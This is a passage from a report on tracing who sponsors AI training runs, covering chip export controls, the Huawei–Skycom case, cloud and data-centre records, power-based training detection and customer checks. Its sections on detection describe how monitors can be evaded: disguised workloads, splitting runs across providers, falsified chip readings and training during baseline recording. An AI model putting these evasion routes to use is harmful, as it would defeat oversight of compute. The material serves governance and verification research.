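The Affiliates Rule applies to foreign companies, so its return would not stop a US manufacturer from selling to a US company with Chinese owners. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026) discusses a CBS News investigation of such buyers. One of Nvidia's "preferred partners" is a California company owned by a Chinese firm. Another California company changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent. Some of these firms then leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia.

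Kenyon argues that compliance staff often check a customer's name against the sanctions lists, see a US address and stop. A list check would have missed both companies. The renamed one shows why old filings are useful, because its former name is on file in California but not on a current invoice. Chinese ownership of a US company is lawful, though, and the CBS findings do not show that any particular chip went to a prohibited user.

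Checking the buyer's address can also show whether the company operates there. The New York Times found empty offices at the addresses of two Chinese companies with US approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Receptionists in the buildings did not know the companies. The companies' executives often had links to other firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military.

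These buyers applied openly as Chinese companies and received licences, so the weakness was in finding out who was behind them. An empty registered office is weak evidence, because it is common enough among honest companies. The executives' links are stronger evidence, but they are links between people, and a 50 per cent rule would miss them if the sanctioned firms own no shares in the buyer. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was checking whether buyers kept to their licence terms. The number of chips would make any such check difficult. Kenyon puts the approvals for Chinese buyers at nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in the six months to May 2026.

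### Huawei's company in Iran

Ownership tracing seldom reaches a jury, but it did in the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and the evidence is public in unusual detail.

Skycom was a Hong Kong company that worked mainly in Iran. Hua Ying, a Huawei subsidiary, owned all of it in February 2007 and transferred the shares that November to Canicula Holdings, a shell company that Huawei also controlled. This account comes from the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. An earlier affidavit, which the Institute for Science and International Security quotes, also described a sham sale, but the institute's summary puts it in 2009. Dated filings are the way to resolve such a conflict.

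The transfer changed little about how Skycom worked. Its board consisted of Huawei employees, including Meng from February 2008 to April 2009. Huawei made Skycom's significant decisions and supplied the manager of its Iranian business. In August 2012, an internal Huawei document still listed Skycom among "other Huawei subsidiaries".

In December 2012 Reuters reported that Skycom had offered embargoed American computer equipment in Iran, and in January 2013 it reported that Meng had sat on Skycom's board. Huawei described Skycom as a business partner, and Huawei employees told the company's banks the same thing when the banks began asking questions.

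On 22 August 2013, Meng met an HSBC executive in Hong Kong and went through slides in Chinese, with an interpreter. She called Huawei's relationship with Skycom "normal business cooperation" and said that Huawei had once been a shareholder but had sold all its shares. The second statement was particularly misleading because Huawei had transferred the shares to another company it controlled. HSBC received an English copy of the slides in September and kept Huawei as a customer.

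The obvious follow-up question was who had bought the shares. According to the affidavit, Huawei employees were signatories on several Skycom bank accounts between 2007 and 2013, and Skycom held at least one account at HSBC. If they were signatories on an HSBC account, the bank could also have compared the names on its own forms with a list of Huawei staff.

### The evidence that exposed control

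Reporters and prosecutors eventually found a link of nearly every kind in the first table.

Meng's directorship of Skycom was the first important link to Huawei to become public. In 2019, a further Reuters investigation, carried by Global News, found that a senior Huawei executive had apparently become Skycom's manager in Iran, based on filings and other documents from Iran and Syria.

**Bank signatories.** The same investigation found that at least three people had signing rights over both Huawei's and Skycom's bank accounts in Iran. This kind of overlap is hard to explain if two companies are only partners.

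Skycom's employees used email addresses ending in huawei.com and believed they worked for Huawei. Law360's *Skycom Engineer Says Huawei Was His Real Boss In Iran* reports that an engineer testified at the trial that he, too, believed he worked for Huawei.

Huawei employees negotiated with a British staffing company that supplied engineers for Skycom's work. The staffing company then received at least $7.5 million from Skycom's accounts in about 80 payments. The payments were in US dollars and passed through the American banking system, which helped bring the matter under US law. Skycom made about $100 million of dollar transactions through HSBC between 2010 and 2014.

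Skycom's memoranda of understanding bore Huawei's logo. Meng had a file of "suggested talking points" that closely matched what she told HSBC. Later Reuters reporting, also carried by Global News, used internal records to show that Huawei's efforts to obscure the relationship came after the first article, but Canicula had owned the shares for five years by then.

Each of the three tests would have identified Huawei if someone had looked behind Canicula. Huawei owned Skycom through Canicula, ran the business, and has its headquarters in Shenzhen. Someone who traced the shares only as far as Canicula would have identified a separate company as the owner.

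### The New York trial

Canada detained Meng in December 2018 on a US warrant. Under the 2021 agreement, she accepted the statement of facts as true, and the United States agreed to withdraw its extradition request and eventually drop the charges against her. She had a strong incentive to sign, which would cast serious doubt on the statement if it were the only evidence. But its central claims match company filings, bank records and what employees said.

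Huawei tried to keep the statement out of its own case, but Judge Ann Donnelly allowed it in June 2026 because Meng had described what she did in her job and Huawei had adopted what she said (Stanciuc, 2026, *Huawei CFO’s admissions can be used against the company, US judge rules*). Prosecutors had already cut down the charges in April, which moved the trial from June to September (Bishop, 2026, *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall*).

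Huawei's main defence on the Iranian charges was that the banks knew about its dealings there and were competing for its business. Its lawyers showed jurors a large set of documents to support this, according to Law360's *Huawei's Iran Dealings Were No Secret To Banks, Jury Hears*. Jurors also spent days on whether there was a money trail from Skycom, according to Law360's *Iran Money Trail Takes Center Stage At Huawei's RICO Trial*. A former HSBC executive testified for the prosecution that Meng's assurances in 2013 had led him to think the business was proper.

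The defence addressed whether anyone had deceived the banks. It was a weaker answer to the evidence on ownership, because a bank could know that Huawei sold equipment in Iran without knowing that Huawei controlled Skycom.

On 24 November 2026 the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The jury acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and of conspiring to obstruct justice (Freifeld, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*, 2026). Huawei rejects the verdict and says it will appeal (EconoTimes, *Huawei rejects US conviction for trade secret theft and fraud*, 2026). The court had not yet set penalties at the time of the verdict.

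Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody outside this one knows which evidence counted most. But the Iran-related convictions are hard to reconcile with Huawei's account of Skycom as an independent partner. The convictions came nearly fourteen years after the first Reuters article, and only after prosecutors had called more than 60 witnesses.

### What a compute investigator could expect to find

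Someone tracing a training run could expect to find evidence like Meng's directorship if the company that signed is registered somewhere like Hong Kong, Singapore or Malaysia, where filings name directors and shareholders. Online staff profiles and job advertisements may also connect engineers to another employer. These are good leads, but on their own they would not have proved control of Skycom. For a Delaware company, filings may not even name the shareholders.

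The files of whoever negotiated with the buyer are likely to contain better evidence. Reserving two thousand chips takes weeks of messages about price, networking and delivery, so a reseller or cloud company should know who took part and which email domains they used. The British staffing company dealt with Huawei's employees although it was working for Skycom. A reseller that dealt with a sponsor's staff in the same way could often provide the correspondence voluntarily, if its contracts and privacy law allow.

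An investigator without legal powers will probably see bank mandates, internal lists of subsidiaries and talking points only if someone leaks them. Sworn admissions by senior executives are even rarer than such leaks, and Meng made hers after fighting extradition for nearly three years.

Skycom also had a payroll and enough daily business in Iran to need an office manager for years. A company set up to sign one cloud contract may have no employees and may last only a few months, so a lack of staff records would not prove that it isn't a front. Its payments should be easier to notice than Skycom's payments to the staffing company, which averaged about $94,000, because a large training run can cost millions of dollars. A company with no other business has to get that money from somebody. Bank and loan records could identify who supplied it, but they would not show whose code ran on the chips.

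## What data centres and cloud companies can see of a tenant's work

A large training run leaves technical records as well as contracts, invoices and power bills. The chips' owner tracks its servers, and a cloud company logs jobs and logins. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers already collect enough data, mostly for billing and maintenance, to estimate what type of work a customer is doing and how much computing it uses. The study mostly assumes that one provider deals directly with the customer. When there are several tenancies between them, each company has only part of the evidence, and perhaps none can connect the machines to the sponsor on its own.

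### How training differs from serving a model

Chips that train a model together compute at the same time, then pause to combine their corrections, and these pauses are visible in their power use. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper proposing a new power supply for training racks, reports that an Nvidia H100's power use falls by about 80% within milliseconds when the chips start to communicate. The power use of a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. The computing phase typically takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

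Serving a model means using the finished weights to answer requests. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the system keeps adding them to the batch and removing them, so power use fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

Training and serving a model also produce different network traffic. Training servers exchange large, regular bursts of data with each other but little with the outside world once the training data has arrived, whereas a served model constantly receives requests and returns answers. Training also runs at a nearly constant rate for days or weeks and then stops, while use of a served model tends to rise and fall with demand. Uptime Institute's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026) describes training hardware as either fully engaged or completely idle.

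### What each party records

A managed job scheduler is software that assigns customers' jobs to chips. A cloud company that runs one knows much more about its tenants' work than a company that leases out bare servers. Practice varies, especially among colocation operators and resellers, but the usual division is roughly this:

| Party | Usually records | Could also record | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
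| Colocation operator | Power per rack or circuit, cooling, visitors, deliveries, cables to outside networks | Power several times a second; serial numbers on arrival | Software, traffic within the tenant's network, the tenant's customers |
| Bare-metal lessor | Serial numbers, which tenant had which servers and when, faults and repairs | Power per server; traffic volumes, if it runs the network | Jobs, code and, as a rule, how busy the chips are |
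| Neocloud with a managed scheduler | Job logs, chip use, accounts, login addresses, traffic volumes, bills | Second-by-second chip readings for a whole run; the customer's stated purpose | Who is behind the account |
| Large cloud company | The same, plus fuller identity and payment records | The same, compared across its data centres | Who is behind the account; on bare metal, most activity inside the server |
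| Reseller | Customer's name, orders, payments, support messages | Each customer's share of a larger block; the party the customer is buying for | The machines and jobs, unless its supplier shares that data |

Providers interviewed for *Governing Through the Cloud* said they often collect data on chip use and traffic to improve their services. They do not ordinarily read customers' code or data, and their terms generally allow them to do so only with permission, for maintenance or when the law requires it.

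The study also rates how easily a customer could falsify each kind of record. Names, billing addresses and other identity details are fairly easy to fake. The number of chips and hours on a bill is very hard to fake, because the provider generates those figures. A provider's evidence therefore tends to be weakest on the customer's identity, which is what an investigator most needs.

### One run on 512 chips

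Tavrin, an invented developer, wants to train a model with 30 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections to the weights. The run needs 6 × 30 billion × 2 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²³, calculations. 512 H100 chips running at about 40% of their rated speed would finish it in about 20 days.

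Ansel Data, a company with two employees, signs on Tavrin's behalf and reserves the chips for 21 days. It buys from a reseller, which has an account at a neocloud. The neocloud leases 64 eight-chip servers from a lessor, and the lessor keeps them in a colocation operator's building.

The colocation operator's meters show the load on one group of racks rising on the second day and falling 20 days later. By *EasyRider*'s figures, the chips alone draw about 358 kilowatts while computing and 72 while communicating. If they compute 70% of the time, they average about 270 kilowatts, and a meter that stores one reading every few minutes records only that average. The visitor log lists the lessor's technicians, the delivery notes are for the lessor's servers, and nothing in the building's files mentions Ansel or Tavrin.

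The lessor has the serial numbers of all 64 servers, their rack positions, the neocloud's lease and a few repair tickets. It could prove which machines were in use, but it doesn't know what they were used for.

The neocloud's scheduler has the fullest record of the work. Its log shows one job on 512 chips, submitted from the reseller's account, with near-constant chip use and a restart after each hardware failure. The log may also label the job "train", but the label is limited evidence of training because it mostly reflects the type of job the user chose to submit. According to NVIDIA's *Monitor Workloads by Category*, a guide to the company's Run:ai scheduler, each job type gets a default category, such as building, training or deploying models, and administrators can change the category assigned to each type.

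The neocloud's network log shows more. About 8 terabytes of text came in at the start, or roughly 2 trillion tokens at four bytes each. On the last day 60 gigabytes went out, which is the size of 30 billion weights at two bytes each. The address that received that data may be the best lead in the chain, because it could point to whoever has the model. If the address belongs to a storage company, the investigator also needs that company's customer records.

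The reseller's files contain Ansel's contract and payment records, an invoice for 258,048 chip-hours, and emails about setting up the network. If one of Tavrin's engineers wrote those emails, the reseller may have the only record outside Ansel that names Tavrin.

If Ansel had rented the same chips directly from a large cloud company, that company would have the contract, payment records, login addresses, job log and serial numbers. An investigator could then trace a chip to a customer with a single request, but that customer would still be Ansel.

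Even without the job log, a cloud company can use the bill to calculate the most computing the run could have used. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this maximum the theoretical compute budget, which is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed and the hours rented. Here it is about 9.3 × 10²³ calculations, roughly two and a half times what Tavrin used. Both figures are below 1% of the 10²⁶ threshold in the US reporting rule that the government rescinded in January 2025.

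### How nested tenancy splits the records

In this chain, the colocation operator has physical access to the machines but doesn't know the reseller exists, while the reseller can name Ansel but may not know which building the chips are in. To connect the two, an investigator must match the records of neighbouring companies in the chain using a shared detail, such as a server number, an account name or, as in Megaspeed's contracts, a quantity. If each company bills for exactly what its customer uses, several invoices will show the same figure of 258,048 chip-hours.

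Bulk purchases prevent that match. If the reseller rents 2,048 chips under one account and divides them among four customers, the neocloud bills the reseller for 1,032,192 chip-hours and records every job under the reseller's account. Only the reseller's allocation records could then connect Tavrin's job to Ansel. A separate account for each end customer would preserve the link at little cost. The match also depends on timing, because companies usually keep invoices for years to satisfy tax law but may delete detailed operating logs within weeks.

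If a developer splits the run among several providers, no single provider has a record of all 512 chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that traffic volumes and network addresses might reveal the connection, but detection would be difficult unless providers shared information. Some training methods need little communication between sites. For example, INTELLECT-1, a model openly trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

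*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that splitting the training of a next-generation model to stay below a reporting threshold would take more than ten providers, and that few companies have enough chips. This is reasonable for the very largest models, but a developer could find four providers with 128 chips each much more easily.

### Tests that tell training from other work

Workload classification is the automatic sorting of computing jobs into training, serving and other types. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cited a classifier that reached 95% accuracy on data from more than 3,000 jobs. It cautioned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, also published in 2024, listed detecting large training runs without loss of privacy as an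 unsolved problem.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported better results in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They read nine standard chip counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It also worked on chip models that were not in the data used to build it. Its false-positive rate was about 3%, so a provider that checked 1,000 non-training jobs would wrongly flag about 30.

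That accuracy depends on genuine readings. In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider controls the software that runs beneath the tenant's own and can take the readings itself, but a bare-metal tenant could report false values.

A probe outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed probably limits this update, so the chip draws a quieter current than in the rest of the training step.

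A monitor can compare a chip's activity with a record of permitted work instead of with examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes this method on an H200. The operator declares the chip's work, an inspector records the current while the chip does that work, and the monitor later flags anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared serving, with a median delay of three seconds.

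The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 512 chips would produce about 58 false alarms an hour, so a large site would have to combine readings before acting on them. The recordings of permitted work are another weak point. If they leave out a permitted activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious. But if someone trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

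Both probe studies used a single chip, and somebody has to attach a probe to every chip monitored, so metering a whole building would be far simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm in power use that comes from chips training in lockstep, roughly one cycle a second, and tracked it as it sped up and slowed down. With five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A colocation operator's ordinary log, with one average every few minutes, would be too coarse to show the rhythm.

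That study used simulated data, and the method would be harder to use in a real building. Other work, including large batches of serving jobs, can draw power in a similar rhythm. Equipment like *EasyRider* spreads power changes over tens of seconds to protect the grid, so an honest operator may install it and unintentionally hide the signal. The meter would then have to sit between the smoothing equipment and the chips, possibly inside each rack.

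Some openly conducted training may also be too slow for the method to detect. It searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, but Trinity Large took about 22 seconds per step. The method would have missed that run unless exchanges within each step produced a faster rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could search for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of data.

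All these teams also tested deliberate disguises. Detection held up against most of them but fell sharply for a few that were new to the classifier. But the methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which would stretch Tavrin's 20 days to 4 to 9.5 weeks and increase the bill. In the facility study, the most effective disguise escaped detection in 13% of runs over a full day, but it needed 93% more computing in a small-scale test.

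Power readings show the type of computing more reliably than the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden work could have run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the types may also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so much of the training can look like serving a model to users.

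These methods help an investigator who arrives six months later only if somebody kept the readings. Storage is hardly an obstacle. Nine counters read every second on 512 chips for 21 days produce about 8.4 billion readings. At four bytes each, they take up some 33 gigabytes, little more than half the size of Tavrin's finished model.

### What encrypted chip memory hides

Confidential computing uses encryption to protect a customer's code and data while the machine works on them. On Nvidia's H100, it protects data travelling between the server's main processor and the AI chip, but not the AI chip's own memory or the direct links between chips. The newer Blackwell chips protect those too, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). When all of these are protected, the company that runs the machines can't read or alter the work, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA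 Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

If Tavrin trained on Blackwell chips in this mode, the neocloud could not copy readable weights from the chips' memory, even under a court order. Investigators would lose strong evidence, because comparing such a copy with a published model could show which model the run produced. Even without this mode, they could get a copy only during the run, or later if somebody had kept one, so an investigator who arrives after the run loses less.

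The neocloud would still have the bill, the number of chips, the dates, the traffic volumes and the address that received the 60 gigabytes. The chips also still pause in lockstep when the data is encrypted, so power measurements should still work. A cooperative developer could use the same hardware to prove selected facts about its run.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Detailed monitoring could expose what AI companies most want to protect, including model designs, weights and even users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered all three from physical signals and related leaks. A spy could therefore find an inspector's probe valuable, especially if it records millions of readings a second.

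Several of the largest cloud companies train their own models, so they may also compete with their customers. They could use the bill alone to estimate a rival's computing to within a factor of two or three, and to tell when the training run began and ended. Customers abroad may also worry about government access. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that in 2022 the United States used its foreign-intelligence law to order access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

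The usual reply is that coarse measurements may be enough. Rahman and Tajdari's counters show how hard a chip is working but not its code, data or weights, and one reading a second was enough to recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy fell only slightly when they kept one reading in 256. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes measuring power, traffic and chip use from outside, which it describes as feasible with existing technology. Providers could also keep the data themselves and report a customer only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

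This is a good answer to fears about code and weights. It is less convincing on commercial secrets, because the size and timing of a run are sensitive and even the least detailed records reveal them. It also doesn't address identity, because no chip reading contains a customer's name, so a provider still needs separate checks on who its customers are. Those checks involve personal data, which can be legally difficult to send abroad. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two agreements for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

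## Customer checks and where they stop

Most compute sellers already check new customers to some degree, if only to be sure of getting paid. In Tavrin's chain, the reseller would check Ansel Data, the neocloud would check the reseller and the lessor would check the neocloud. All three know-your-customer (KYC) checks could be accurate and still not identify Tavrin.

### A thorough check on one buyer

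Suppose the reseller checks Ansel properly before renting it 512 chips for 21 days. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the order is worth about $645,000.

The reseller first checks identity by obtaining the register extract and the director's passport, confirming that the signatory has authority to sign, and comparing the names with sanctions lists and the Entity List. Ansel passes because it is a real company with a real director. Talking to the director about the order is a better test, since a nominee who has never seen it will struggle to discuss it.

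The reseller next checks who owns Ansel. Ansel supplies a signed declaration of its beneficial owner, but a nominee can sign one too, and the reseller can't check it against most ownership registers. The reseller can ask for any nominee agreement and for the name of the person who approves spending. Even a false declaration has some value because it leaves a signed record. What Huawei's staff told banks about Skycom was central to the fraud case against Huawei.

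The purpose of an order is harder to fake, at least to an engineer. The reseller asks how large the model is, how much text it will learn from, who will run the job and where the weights will go. The answers should fit the order. For example, a company that says it is adapting a small model has little use for 512 linked chips. Ansel's two employees may have to bring one of Tavrin's engineers onto the call to answer these questions, and the reseller can then ask who employs that engineer.

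A payment from Ansel's own bank account passes the simplest source-of-funds check. The reseller sees only that transfer, but Ansel's bank can see that the money came from Tavrin two days earlier. To find this out, the reseller would need Ansel's bank statements and the agreement behind Tavrin's payment. A two-person company with $645,000 to spend should be able to explain where the money came from, and a loan from an investor would be an acceptable explanation.

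The usual question about resale is easy to get around. Ansel can truthfully say it isn't reselling anything, because its contract with Tavrin is for a finished model. The reseller would do better to get written answers on who directs the work, who pays for it and who will receive the weights.

The reseller should check the customer again whenever the owner, payer or login addresses change. But the most revealing event in this run, the transfer of 60 gigabytes of weights, happens on the last day, when cutting off the customer would achieve little. The transfer appears in the neocloud's network log, so the reseller would learn of it only if the neocloud reported it.

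A reseller that did all this would have a fair chance of finding Tavrin. The neocloud has no dealings with Ansel, so it would have to rely on the reseller's checks.

### How banks deal with customers they can't see

Banks have had this problem for much longer. A Nairobi bank with no American branch can offer dollar payments by opening an account at a New York bank, known as a correspondent account. The New York bank's customer is the Nairobi bank, and the New York bank may know nothing about the exporter whose money passes through. If a smaller bank sends its own customers' payments through the Nairobi bank's account, bankers call this nesting, and it works much like a nested tenancy.

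The Patriot Act of 2001 bars US banks from holding these accounts for shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country, and requires them to take reasonable steps to stop foreign banks from giving shell banks indirect access. US banks must also assess each foreign bank's business, its supervision at home and its use of the account. If a foreign bank is riskier, they must find out whether it serves other banks. The US government can demand records from the foreign bank itself. If that bank neither complies nor contests the demand in court, the New York bank must close the account within ten business days after officials notify it.

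A separate US rule makes each bank pass on the sender's name and other details with any transfer of $3,000 or more.

Under international standards, the Nairobi bank checks its own customers. The New York bank is expected to assess how well it does this, but does not have to check every customer itself. The equivalent for compute would be a neocloud that examines its resellers' checks and can ask for the file on any of their customers.

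The comparison fails in several ways. A payment needs a named recipient to arrive, but a training job can run under the reseller's account name, and no rule requires the reseller to pass on the customer's name. Banks also need licences, so the New York bank can find out who supervises the Nairobi bank, but in most places anyone can become a compute reseller by registering a company.

Banks also have more power over a customer that lies. A foreign bank needs dollar payments every day, so losing its account harms it immediately. A chip seller that discovers a lie after delivery can refuse the next order, but the chips it has already supplied keep working. A bank can sometimes freeze money, but nobody can reliably recall model weights once someone has copied them.

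A neocloud with ten thousand chips may have only a few dozen customers, so it can look at each one more closely than a large bank with millions can. That still may not be enough, since HSBC kept Huawei as a customer after Huawei's chief financial officer explained Skycom to the bank in person.

### American attempts to require checks

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American networks. The order directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

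Three years later, on 29 January 2024, Commerce published a proposal covering "infrastructure as a service", or rented computing on which customers run software they choose. US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). Crowell & Moring explain that a provider would also have had to ensure that its foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, which is close to the banking model. The proposal allowed one year to set up such a programme, according to a note on the legal-news site Mondaq.

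The second part of the proposal would have required providers and resellers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks. The Commerce Secretary could have granted exemptions or restricted customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

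The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. Its AI part was based on an order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order still seems to be in force, so Commerce could probably revive the identity checks without a new order. Until it does, neither the proposal nor the 2021 order requires cloud companies to verify anyone's identity.

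A final rule would have helped with only some chains. If Tavrin's neocloud were American and both the reseller and Ansel were foreign, the reseller would have had to verify Ansel's identity. But the rule would not have covered Megaspeed or Indosat, because neither was a US provider or was reselling a US provider's service.

BIS took a different approach on 13 May 2025, when it issued guidance for companies that export advanced chips. The guidance lists warning signs and suggests checks. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) describes the list as illustrative and as a supplement to BIS's older know-your-customer guidance. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the signs include sudden jumps in orders and the use of residential addresses. Crowell & Moring also cites buyers that give no final delivery or installation address, and data centres that cannot confirm they have the infrastructure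 for the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggests that exporters check the buyer's date of incorporation and ownership, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*. It also suggests asking the data centre for a written statement that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the site can run the servers. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that BIS also recommended site visits or independent auditors, and an assessment of whether a data centre can operate servers drawing more than 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power roughly 7,000 H100 chips, including their servers and cooling.

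These checks are better at detecting smuggling than hidden rental. A smuggler has to move the chips elsewhere, so an empty or underpowered site is a good clue. A company that installs its servers and rents them to an undisclosed sponsor can pass every check of the site. Speedmatrix had a 96-megawatt lease. Megaspeed's recent incorporation would have been a warning sign, but a weak one.

BIS addressed sponsorship more directly in a policy statement issued with the guidance. It warned that supplying chips to foreign data-centre companies may require a licence if those companies use them to train models "for or on behalf of" parties headquartered in China. The law firm Hughes Hubbard reads that phrase as covering both direct and indirect arrangements. However, the statement concerned controls on weapons and military-intelligence work, so it did not ban rentals generally.

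BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the 2025 guidance. The guidance creates no separate duty to check customers, but it affects what a seller can later deny knowing. Under US export rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a seller deliberately avoids the facts. Reed Smith's summary therefore warns companies against "self-blinding". The remote-access rule of November 2026 has its own due-diligence requirements.

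India's record-keeping rule for cloud customers is broader than any the United States has adopted. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and providers of rented virtual servers to record each customer's verified name and address, ownership pattern and purpose for hiring the service. They must keep those records for at least five years after the service ends. An investigator who reached an Indian provider in time could therefore expect answers to two of the questions the reseller asked Ansel, although the customer would have supplied both answers.

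### Checks above a computing threshold

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the fullest case for applying bank-style customer checks to AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that the US government require compute providers to run these checks on customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold would change over time so that the scheme covers only the most capable models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would build up the staff to run and enforce the scheme with industry, and would encourage other countries to adopt compatible rules.

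The threshold is also the main answer to the objection about cost. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the rescinded US reporting rule, would take 28 million chip-hours on Nvidia's B300, assuming about 2.5 petaflops per chip and 40% of rated speed. At the recent rental price of $7.19 an hour, that would cost about $200 million. If a thorough check cost $100,000 (an invented but generous figure), it would add 0.05% to the cost of the run.

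The check would add proportionally more to the cost of smaller runs. Trinity Large's 1.6 million chip-hours would cost about $12 million at the same price, and the check would add nearly 1%. It would add more than 15% to Ansel's order. Even at full speed, Trinity Large's chips could not have performed much more than a seventh of 10²⁶ calculations, so a threshold at that level would have missed both runs. The scheme is cheap for runs above the threshold, but lowering the threshold far enough to catch Tavrin would require a much lighter check.

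Another objection is that customers who dislike questions can go to providers that don't ask them. Something like this happened in India in 2022, when several VPN companies removed their servers from the country rather than keep the required records. Egan and Heim's answer is to align the rules internationally. The United States can also influence foreign providers that want American chips by attaching conditions to their supply. That reply is fairly strong for now, but it weakens as chips from other countries improve, and it does little about chips that foreign providers already own.

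A sponsor could also avoid a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by placing ten orders of a tenth that size, or more than ten to make up for lost efficiency. Some bank customers similarly divide cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, and US law makes the splitting itself a crime. A compute rule could also outlaw splitting, and could add up all orders with the same beneficial owner. The very largest runs would be hard to split anyway, because few providers have enough chips.

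Adding up orders works only if somebody knows they belong together. That is easy when they are all in one company's name, but ten orders from ten companies like Ansel, each with its own nominee, look like ten small customers, and none would receive the check that might reveal the connection. To find it, providers would need to run at least a light check on customers below the threshold, and a government office would need to compare the providers' records for shared payers, engineers or delivery addresses for the weights.

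### Nvidia's conditions in 2026

While these proposals were pending, Nvidia and its sellers began setting their own conditions, in addition to the company records and evidence of nationality that Nvidia already requested from large buyers. Most public information about the new conditions comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

By July 2026 Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of approved Asian buyers, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). Tougher checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan excluded more than half of its previous customers there, though they could reapply if they made changes.

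In early November, Nvidia told its neocloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The condition applied only to new contracts. Sales staff and regional teams reportedly passed it on by word of mouth, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it at the time. According to later reports, Nvidia itself said it would not supply customers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms.

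After the remote-access rule took effect, some sellers went further and told neoclouds they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to two people cited by CNBC (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). On the same day, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) carried a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A halt that covers whole countries suggests that Nvidia has limited confidence in its ability to tell one buyer from another, though it may also have needed time to work out how to comply with the rule.

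The newest condition is the most useful for tracing and the least well documented. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information, a technology publication, that neoclouds must now give Nvidia a list of their customers, with the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre is running late, which would leave fewer of them sitting in boxes. Nvidia has not published these requirements and declined to comment. If they work as described, Nvidia's files will include the name of the company that rents the chips, which its sales ledger lacked in the INF Tech case.

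### Whether a seller can verify the answers

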